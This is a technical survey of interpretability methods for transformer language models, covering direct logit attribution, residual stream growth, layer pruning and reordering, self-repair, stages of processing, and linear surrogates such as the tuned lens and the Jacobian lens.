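Direct logit attribution assumes that what a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end of the model. Elhage and colleagues had found hints that some components erase earlier writes, and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows a clear case in a four-layer model. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays almost intact through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it.

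To check that the later heads were responding to the earlier one, the researchers subtracted its output from the information the later heads copy. The proportion of the vector left after the third layer's attention step rose from 0.12 to 0.91.

The first-layer head writes a similar vector whatever the context, and later heads remove it. The vector happens to point towards certain tokens, including "bottom". When the model correctly continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", direct logit attribution makes the head appear to help. The head appeared to help just as much when the researchers fed it unrelated text.

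Subtraction would give different results depending on where the block ends. If the block contains only the first two layers, Δ includes the write but not the erasure, so "bottom" may appear among the promoted tokens. If the block also contains the third layer, Δ includes both, and they mostly cancel. Grouping layers therefore avoids this error if the erasing heads fall inside the block. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their result does not show how common such erasures are in large models.

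### How the stream grows with depth

The residual stream usually gets longer as it passes through the model. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth that often reaches several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers. Some growth is to be expected from addition alone. If a layer adds w to the stream h, the squared length becomes

|h + w|² = |h|² + |w|² + 2h·w,

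so any write perpendicular to the stream makes it longer.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that writes are nearly perpendicular to the stream at all depths in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. They also get longer with depth, especially in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where their length grows up to tenfold.

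Every layer works on a normalized copy of the stream, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update that barely affects a long vector can turn a short one considerably. For example, a perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 5 by 45 degrees, but turns a stream of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. A longer Δ late in the model may therefore turn the stream less than a shorter Δ near the beginning.

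Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, dealt with this by dividing the length of each layer's write by the length of the stream it joins. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. This is consistent with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that writes get longer, because the stream gets longer too.

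Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each write and the stream. If features are perpendicular to one another, a negative cosine means the layer is erasing features, a positive one means it is strengthening them, and one near zero suggests it is writing new ones. Apart from some early layers, the first half of the model mostly erased features, and the second half mostly strengthened them. The researchers caution that features in superposition are not perpendicular, and that the cosine does not reveal new features written alongside an erasure.

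Both measures work for a whole block. In the two-coordinate example, |Δ|/|h_N| is 8/5 = 1.6 and the cosine between Δ and h_N is 0.8. The block made a large change, mostly in the direction the stream already pointed.

Direct logit attribution also makes blocks at different depths comparable, since it divides every write by the length of the final stream, but it can understate early blocks. An early write of length 5 counts for very little if the final stream has length 1,000, even though it may have turned the stream by 45 degrees at the time and every later layer may have depended on it.

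Srivastava and Kanan disagree with the many researchers who regard norm growth as a defect, which several newer architectures try to suppress. In 16 pretrained models, they found that the gains applied before each MLP change systematically with depth, and they interpret this pattern as a way of encoding the layer's position. Models they trained with an explicit version of the pattern had lower loss than the standard designs they tested, even though the models' streams grew more. If the gains do encode depth, that is another reason to be cautious about reading early vectors through the final normalization, whose gains belong to the end of the model.

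### Why early differences read poorly

Direction is a bigger obstacle than length to reading an early Δ. The unembedding maps directions in the last layer's stream to tokens, and earlier layers need not use the same directions. Lombardo and colleagues measured how often the logit lens ranks the final token first. The rate was about 1% in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3 to 10% in the middle layers, and 30 to 50% in the last fifth.

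The same study also used the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding. After only one layer, the tuned lens ranked the final token first in 28 to 33% of cases. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the original paper on the method, gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Early vectors apparently already contain information about the next token, in directions that the unembedding does not pick out. However, some of the tuned lens's success may come from the learned correction itself, which could learn which token usually follows the current one. The Jacobian lens also corrects early vectors before applying the unembedding.

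A better translation into tokens would solve only part of the problem, because much of what early layers write is input for later layers and does not directly favour any next token. In induction, for example, the first head records the previous token, and the prediction depends on that record even though the previous token is not the one the model should predict. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B greatly changes what the model computes at later positions, while skipping layers in the second half has little effect there. The logit lens also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model, so token lists are probably most informative for blocks in the second half.

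An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence that an early block did nothing important. A readable list also needs checking, because even a random vector has ten highest-scoring tokens, and a reader can often find a theme in ten words. Comparing the list with lists from random vectors of the same length, or from the same block on other texts, shows whether the theme is specific to this Δ.

### From one input to a rule

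On one input, subtraction gives the vector the block added. If the final normalization scale is held fixed, it also shows how much that vector contributed directly to each logit. It does not show what in the input caused the block to add that vector.

The cupboard sentence alone could easily mislead someone into thinking that the first-layer head had recognized a choice between top and bottom. The researchers ruled this out only by giving the head 300 other texts. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts with different correct answers and combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run and measures the effect.

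A researcher can test a block in the same way by replacing h_N with vectors from other texts and recording Δ each time. Attention complicates this because the block also uses earlier positions. Replacing the input at only one position leaves the rest of the original text in place, while replacing it everywhere makes it harder to tell which part mattered. If a token stays near the top of the list through all these changes, the block probably promotes it regardless of context. If it disappears, the researcher has found an input that the rule depends on, but still has to work out how the rule uses it.

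## Which layers belong together, and what happens when they are removed?

Subtraction works for any choice of first and last layer, so a researcher has to decide where a block should begin and end. Much of the evidence on this comes from pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Researchers who prune a model look for a block that does as little as possible, rather than the layers with one recognizable job that an interpreter wants. Their experiments are still useful for interpretation because they show which layers a model can do without and how much their order matters.

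### Measuring how far a block turns the stream

Pruning studies usually judge a block by the angle between its input and its output. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

cos(h_N, h_M) = (h_N · h_M) / (|h_N| |h_M|).

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, average this cosine over many tokens for a single layer and subtract the average from 1. They call the result Block Influence. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, convert the cosine into an angular distance:

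d(h_N, h_M) = (1/π) · arccos(cos(h_N, h_M)).

This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for opposite vectors. To remove n layers, Gromov and colleagues compute the distance across every run of n consecutive layers, average it over many texts, and choose the run with the smallest average. They measure it at the last token of each text because only that token's vector can depend on the whole text.

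A block can turn the stream less than one of its layers does. In the earlier two-layer example, the stream went from (1, 0, 2) to (4, 0, 2) and then to (2, 1, 2). The first layer turned it by 36.9 degrees and the second by 26.6 degrees, but the angle between the block's input and output is 26.6 degrees because the second layer reversed part of the first layer's change. This can't be seen from single-layer scores, so it is better to measure the block as a whole.

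Angular distance also ignores length, as *FinerCut* (2024) points out. A block that doubled its input would therefore appear to do nothing, even though every later update would then change the residual stream's direction less.

The angle is also biased towards late blocks, because a write of the same size turns a longer stream less. Men and colleagues show that in a newly initialized model the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. With perpendicular writes of length 1, as in the earlier example, the cosine between the stream before and after a block of n layers is √(k/(k+n)), where k is the number of earlier layers. For eight layers, this is 0.82 after 16 earlier layers and 0.94 after 64. The search would pick the latest block even though every layer wrote the same amount.

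The measure still works fairly well for pruning. Men and colleagues compared four ways of ranking layers, and Block Influence did best. Gahtan and colleagues found that it also ranked layers better than a version of their own effective-depth measure. But the ranking may depend on what the pruned model is for. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes recent work on Llama and Qwen models in which which layers looked redundant depended substantially on the objective used to assess them.

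### Deleting layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an early test that deleted a transformer's layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. A 2016 study of image-recognition networks with additive connections had found much the same.

Men and colleagues then removed many layers at once, taking 10 of the 40 out of Llama-2-13B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 55.0 to 54.7 according to their main results, although their introduction gives 52.2. Other measures worsened much more. When they removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarizing articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine of 32 layers left the MMLU score unchanged but raised perplexity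 from 8.0 to 40.8.

Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive layers and then retrained the models briefly to repair the damage, a step they call healing. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, and then dropped suddenly to the 25% that guessing would achieve. The point of collapse varied widely:

| Models | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
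| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The layers removed from the Llama-2 models, nearly half of the total, do contribute to the output, since the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every removal. In Llama-2-70B, scores also fell from the first removals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU is less sensitive to this damage because the right letter only has to outscore three others, whereas the loss depends on the exact probability of every next token.

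Men and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate when a pruned model writes a longer answer. Gromov and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. The scores again stayed fairly flat at first as layers were removed, so length alone does not explain the damage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter less for storing knowledge than for reasoning.

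The last layer is an exception to the rule that deep layers are expendable. Removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.4, but removing only its attention step had almost no effect. Men and colleagues conclude that the final MLP works as part of the step that turns vectors into tokens.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why other deep layers are easier to remove. Many attention heads in those layers put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, and removing such heads left accuracy close to normal.

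### Changing the order of the layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle of a model, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

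Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole stretches of middle layers in Llama2-7B without retraining it. From least to most harmful, the main results were:

| What they did to the middle layers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ran them in random order | Among the mildest |
| Ran them in reverse order | Somewhat worse |
| Ran them all on the same input and averaged the outputs | Worse again |
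| Skipped them | Worse again |
| Replaced them all with copies of the centre layer | By far the worst, soon close to guessing |

The model performed better with layers in the wrong order than with those layers removed, so the layers must still write something useful when their input comes from an unusual place. This suggests that the middle layers share a way of representing information. It also makes them natural candidates to treat as a single block, since a description of a block's net function leaves out the order of its steps.

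Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of one layer, and they take the failure of the copies as evidence that the middle layers perform different functions. The comparison with skipping weakens that argument, because skipping removes the same functions and does much less harm. The additional damage must therefore come from the repeated writes. Their measurements support this explanation, because repeating one layer pushed the residual stream away from the vectors that later layers normally receive.

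Mathematics was the most sensitive to layer order. In one GSM8K problem, the model with averaged layers set up the right multiplications but calculated 42 × 3 as 142. Reordering the layers hurt Pythia-6.9B more than it hurt Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

### Do models build on their later layers?

Csordás and colleagues studied what a deep model gains from its depth by skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later positions, and it changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream much less than skipping one in the first half. Yet the second-half layers were about equally important for predicting the next token. They conclude that these layers mostly make separate adjustments to the final probabilities and seldom build on one another.

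Removing late layers may hurt performance on mathematics because a small error in the probabilities is enough to make the model output a wrong digit. A task can therefore need these layers even if they do no step-by-step reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models rely on later layers for harder problems, as one would expect if they solved those problems in more steps. They tested mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and questions that require several facts in sequence. They also trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from each layer of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

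The evidence that models don't use depth step by step is limited. Csordás and colleagues tested only 20 examples at each level of difficulty, and small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps. Kamigaito and colleagues argue from theory that additional layers improve performance only if they behave differently from the existing ones, and that each added layer helps less.

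Gahtan and colleagues tested whether their effective-depth measure predicts how many layers a model can lose. Among eight models, those with fewer distinct states relative to their depth tolerated more deletions. The relationship was weaker when they measured deletions as a share of the model's layers instead of a count, and they call the result suggestive.

### How other layers hide a loss

If a model does worse at a task when a block is removed, its performance depended on something the block did, at least given whatever took the block's place. The result does not show what the block computes. Removing a block that recalls the capital of Texas could reduce accuracy by the same amount as removing a block that puts the recalled answer into the right grammatical form.

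If removing a block doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may not need the block, or other parts may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this compensation, called self-repair, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 prompts about facts and a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the layer's direct logit attribution for the answer. The total effect is how much the answer's logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

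In most layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a removal also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention step, a later attention step often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

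This model showed self-repair even though its developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

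Suppose a head contributes +0.5 to the right token's logit. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Researchers therefore cannot correct for it by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

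Some self-repair needs no response from any later layer. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and the final normalization then enlarges everything that remains. If S is the length-based scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

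The size of this effect depends on what replaces the missing output. One test covered the 2% of tokens where a head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the scale for all of these tokens, while replacing it with output from another text reduced the scale for 91%.

Removing a whole block prevents self-repair by layers inside it, since they disappear too, but later layers can still compensate.

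### Inputs the later layers never saw in training

The other major confound is unfamiliar input, which usually makes a block look more important than it is. Without layers N+1 to M, the next layer receives h_N, although in training it always received h_M. It may respond badly even if the information the block would have added was unimportant. Since self-repair can make the block look less important than it is, a drop in performance is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the block contributes.

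Gromov and colleagues provide some evidence of how much damage comes from the mismatch. They also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last, instead of choosing a block by its angle. Without retraining, Llama-2-70B's accuracy soon fell to near guessing. After healing, the model did about as well as the version pruned by angle.

They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new knowledge. That is plausible, since the retraining used only ordinary web text. But the remaining layers may also have learned to do some of what the removed block did, so we can't conclude from a healed model that the original made no use of the block. Substitution tests put a surrogate in the block's place, which can keep the input to later layers closer to normal without retraining them.

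### Why a small change can matter and a large one can be idle

Suppose the stream near the end of a model is (100, 101), where the first coordinate is the score for token A and the second is the score for token B. A block that adds (2, 0) turns the stream by less than 0.6 degrees but changes the top-scoring token from B to A. Something similar seems to happen in Llama 3.1 70B, where layers in the second half add less relative to the size of the stream but remain about as important for predicting the next token.

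A large change can be idle if a later layer cancels it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x, to which a later component adds a response f:

y = x + f.

In erasure, f is always −x, so y is zero whatever x is. In self-repair, f is zero when x has its normal value and supplies that value when x is missing. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, so a removal test that measures only y cannot distinguish them, even though x contributes nothing to the normal output in erasure and all of it in self-repair.

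To distinguish erasure from self-repair, we also have to look at f. In erasure, f is large in the intact model and disappears when x is removed, while in self-repair f is zero in the intact model and appears only when x is removed. For a real block, this means recording what the later layers write with the block in place and with it removed.

### Where researchers draw the boundaries

Removing or reordering layers gives clues about which ones work alike, but most proposals for dividing a model into stages combine such tests with other measurements. Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

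1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention concentrates on nearby tokens.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up information about meaning and context, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the logit lens approaches the final prediction.
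4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

Lombardo and colleagues divided the layers into three phases by comparing the directions in the residual stream on which neighbouring layers' tuned-lens corrections act most strongly. The similarity between these directions rose at first, stayed high through a long middle section and fell towards the end. They placed the phase boundaries at the two points where this trend changed.

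They suggest that the first phase writes several candidates for the next token in overlapping directions, the second gradually selects one, and the third rewrites it in directions that the unembedding can read. This interpretation is based on correlations, since they did not intervene on the models.

| Study | Models | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Four stages, with a major change about halfway |
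| Sun and colleagues | Llama2 and others | A few first layers, a large middle, one or two last layers |
| Csordás and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Two halves, with some exceptions at the ends |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | On average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth |

The studies agree that the beginning and end of a model differ from the middle, but they disagree on how many layers the end includes. Sun and colleagues put it at one or two layers, and Lombardo and colleagues at about a fifth of the model.

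The four studies also differ on the halfway point. Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues see an important change there, while in the other two studies that point falls inside one long middle section. The choice of lens explains part of the difference, since predictions can be read much earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, and they improve smoothly.

However, Csordás and colleagues did not use a lens in their skipping experiments and still found a change near the middle, so the change is probably real in Llama 3.1 70B. Lombardo and colleagues searched for exactly one boundary in each half of the model, so their method could not have found a third one in the centre.

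It is also unclear how the stages change in deeper models. Lombardo and colleagues report that the middle phase absorbs most of the additional layers, about 0.89 of each extra layer in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2. The linear maps of Csordás and colleagues suggest instead that larger models spread the same work evenly over more layers, which would lengthen all phases in proportion. However, these maps show only a broad correspondence and may be too coarse to settle the question.

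None of these boundaries is sharp. Lad and colleagues stress that stages can overlap and that different kinds of tokens may go through them differently. Lombardo and colleagues' estimates shift by one to three layers depending on how many directions they include. Anyone describing a block should therefore check whether the description still holds when the block's ends are shifted by a few layers. Researchers have also used the Jacobian lens to look for bands of layers.

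## Can a block be replaced by a single matrix?

The simplest surrogate for a block is a matrix W, usually with a constant vector b:

h_M ≈ W h_N + b.

An accurate W and b would fully describe the net function. Contributions from different parts of the input would add up, so a researcher could multiply any direction in the stream by W to learn what the block does with it. But a single matrix cannot be exact, because the MLPs' nonlinear functions and the attention weights both make a layer's response to one direction depend on what else is in the stream, and attention also brings in vectors from earlier positions. The size of the error depends partly on how one chooses the matrix.

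### Fitting a matrix to data

One way to choose W is regression. A researcher records many pairs of h_N and h_M and finds the W and b that minimize

Σ |W h_N + b − h_M|²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Din and colleagues fitted maps of this kind between layers in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). By construction, no other matrix and constant can reach a higher FVE on the recorded pairs. In the study of mathematical concepts mentioned earlier, such maps predicted the directions of unseen concepts across four layers better than assuming no change did, but the vectors of individual texts may be harder to predict.

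A regression map can fit a block's outputs well without matching how the block computes them. Suppose a block outputs 2x₁, and a second coordinate x₂ always equals x₁ in ordinary text. The rules 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then fit the data equally well, although the block uses only the first. The other two give wrong outputs only when the coordinates differ, such as when an experimenter changes x₂ alone.

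The tuned lens, which corrects early vectors before applying the unembedding, also uses a fitted matrix and constant. They stand in for all the layers after layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalization. According to the project's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between this readout and the model's final prediction. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found it more predictive than the logit lens. Since only the prediction counts in training, A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ need not resemble the final stream vector.

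This leaves room for shortcuts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, examines a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, A_ℓ was close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, and without it the two readouts were almost the same. Because b_ℓ is the same for every input, it can raise the scores of common tokens but cannot reflect what the skipped layers do with a particular text.

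### Following a small nudge

The Jacobian avoids the error that regression can produce when two coordinates are equal. Nudging x₂ alone does not change the output, so the Jacobian gives x₂ a factor of 0 and x₁ its correct factor of 2.

If F is the computation and J is its Jacobian at one input s₀, then for inputs close to s₀

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

Hernandez and colleagues used this approximation to study one relation at a time, and Gurnee and colleagues name their work as a forerunner of the Jacobian lens. For the relation "plays the instrument", s is the model's internal vector for a person, such as Miles Davis, and F(s) is its vector for the instrument, here the trumpet. Averaging the approximation over a handful of examples s_i gives one map for the whole relation:

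W = average of J_i, b = average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i.

For some relations, this map comes close to what the model computes. The narrow scope probably helps, because the layers do much the same job for every musician, so their Jacobians should be similar from one musician to the next. But the same layers can also supply birthplaces and employers, and each of those relations would need its own matrix. A set of such maps describes only what the block does for the relations researchers have thought to test.

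### An exact matrix for each input

For a single input, a matrix can reproduce the model's output exactly. Each operation can be written as its input multiplied by a factor that depends on that input. SiLU, a common nonlinear function, is φ(x) · x, with φ(x) between 0 and 1. Attention multiplies vectors by weights and adds them up, and normalization multiplies a vector by a scale. A researcher runs the model once and freezes these factors, weights and scales at their values from that run. Only linear operations remain, and they combine into one matrix for each input token.

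Gurnee and colleagues cite this "detached Jacobian" as the furthest anyone has taken linearization. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the matrix reproduces the output with an error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision.

A detached Jacobian is an exact account of only one run of the block. For example, if x² is written as x · x with one factor frozen, the frozen factor at x = 3 is 3, which gives the correct output, 3 × 3 = 9. (The ordinary slope there is 6, which would give 18.) At x = 4 the factor is 4, and at x = −1 it is −1. Similarly, a block's matrix for one input is wrong for the next, and one has to run the block to find out which matrix applies. To explain the net function, a researcher would still have to explain how the frozen factors depend on the input.

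### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the same matrix for every input. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)].

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian for one pair of positions, which measures how a small change to the stream at position t, just after layer ℓ, changes the final stream vector at position t′. E is the average over all source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the concept's particular use in that prompt. Averaging should keep mainly the general tendency.

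The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The readout is what the model would predict if J_ℓ replaced every layer after ℓ. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the readout would be the logit lens.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding direction is (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. Suppose also that the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first. At layer ℓ the stream is (1, 3), so the logit lens ranks B first. The matrix J_ℓ turns (1, 3) into (1 + 2 × 3, 3) = (7, 3), so the J-lens ranks A first. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens direction of one token, here (1, 2) for A and (0, 1) for B.

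By default, Gurnee and colleagues measured the slopes at the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Their matrix therefore covers a block containing every layer after layer ℓ except the last.

One prompt asked indirectly about Mars, and its answer was "red". The J-lens for Sonnet 4.5 showed "color" first, "Mars" in later layers, and "red" after that. Another prompt had the model copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", though none of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

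To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. For a source token s and a target token t, they put the two J-lens directions side by side in a matrix V and computed

c = V†h, h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the vector stays the same. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after the soccer and rugby directions were swapped, it answered "Rugby".

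The researchers repeated the test across 14 categories and with different parts of each concept's vector. They split each vector into a sum of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder.

| What they swapped | Target word reached the model's top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made of J-lens directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The part made of J-lens directions held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. A small share of the stream can therefore determine the model's reports, so FVE alone is not enough to judge a surrogate. A list of J-lens words is also a very incomplete description of a vector, since most of the variance lies outside those directions.

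### What averaging loses

Consider a stream that holds a single number x, and a block that adds x² to it. The slope of x² is −2 at x = −1 and +2 at x = 1, so the average slope over these two inputs is zero, although the block adds 1 in both cases. The other linear surrogates have different problems:

| Surrogate for what the block adds | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, x² | 1 | 1 | 9 |
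| Regression line fitted at −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average slope times x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope plus constant, as for a relation | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Frozen factor, computed anew for each input | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The block's full output is x + x², and its slopes at x = −1 and x = 1 average to 1. A J-lens fitted on these two inputs would therefore treat the block as if it left its input unchanged.

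Even without averaging, a block's slopes can fail to show what it does. The two-layer block from the beginning adds 3 to the first coordinate, then subtracts 2 if the result exceeds 3, and adds 1 to the second coordinate. Almost everywhere, a tiny nudge to the input is too small to cross the threshold and moves the output by the same amount, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. Multiplying the input by it gives a net change of zero instead of (1, 1, 0). Adding a constant term could account for the average change, but not for how the change depends on the threshold.

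The J-lens may read activations well partly because it leaves out much of what the later layers do. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, compares the J-lens with regression. If a model is currently representing basketball, regression gives the best guess of what it will represent at the end, including associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens instead measures the effect of an infinitesimal nudge, which leaves the nonlinear parts of the model as they were. Its readout therefore excludes that further processing and is closer to what the vector currently contains.

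Averaging over later positions also hides how far a nudge travels. In *J-space, open models*, Elie fitted separate matrices for each distance between t and t′ in six open models. At most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3–6% did. How much the effect faded with distance also depended on the length of the text. In one middle layer of a Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 0.56 times the effect at 12 tokens in 128-token texts, but only 0.26 times in 4,096-token texts. An AI agent ran most of these experiments and wrote nearly all of the account, and Elie does not claim expertise in the field, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

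The effects on later positions are weak, but they seem to matter for the readouts. According to the review, versions of the J-lens that include only the effect on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come a few words later.

### The noisy first third of the model

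J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. They are readable from there to about 92% of the model's depth, a range Gurnee and colleagues call a "workspace". In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain anything the model could put into words that the lens fails to read.

*R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) supports the second explanation. Errors probably build up when slopes are traced back through many layers, so the R-lens changes how the slopes are calculated but not how the model runs. It treats the normalization scale and SiLU's factor φ(x) as constants, much as the detached Jacobian does. Where an MLP multiplies a gate by a value, the R-lens halves the slope through each. For x · x this gives a slope of x instead of 2x, so the slope times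 the input is exactly x². Averaging still causes the earlier problem, because the slopes at −1 and 1 cancel.

With this change, some concepts appear at much earlier layers. In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first shows it at layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it on that token.

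When a lens reads out "Japan" in an early layer, it could be picking up an association with sushi that the model never uses. To check this, the R-lens post reports an ablation test on 30 questions that require two facts. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy far more than removing the J-lens direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the researchers removed directions only in the first half of the layers. In the readout tests, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size. At least for larger models, some of the early noise comes from the J-lens rather than the model.

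The R-lens also changes where the boundaries between bands of layers seem to lie. For Qwen3.6-27B, comparing J-lens directions across layers gave four or five bands, while comparing R-lens directions gave two or three. Bands used to choose a block are therefore worth checking with a second method.

To build the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey group the activations at each layer into clusters and fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, using the R-lens's rules for the slopes. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters with poor readouts, and they filter out spurious tokens. They report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor.

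In the x² example, one cluster could contain the negative inputs and another the positive ones. Their slopes of −2 and +2 would describe the block much better than the average slope of zero. The J++ lens ends with a single matrix for each layer, so it loses this distinction again. Keeping the clusters separate may be useful for imitating a block.

### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with two older lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared neither in the text nor in the answer. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for questions that combine several facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept. It was substantial for foreign-language prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. When the researchers instead measured how closely each lens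 matched the model's own next-token prediction, the ranking was reversed:

| Lens | Finding intermediate concepts | Matching the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Best | Worst |
| Logit lens | Second | Second through most of the model |
| Tuned lens | Worst | Best |

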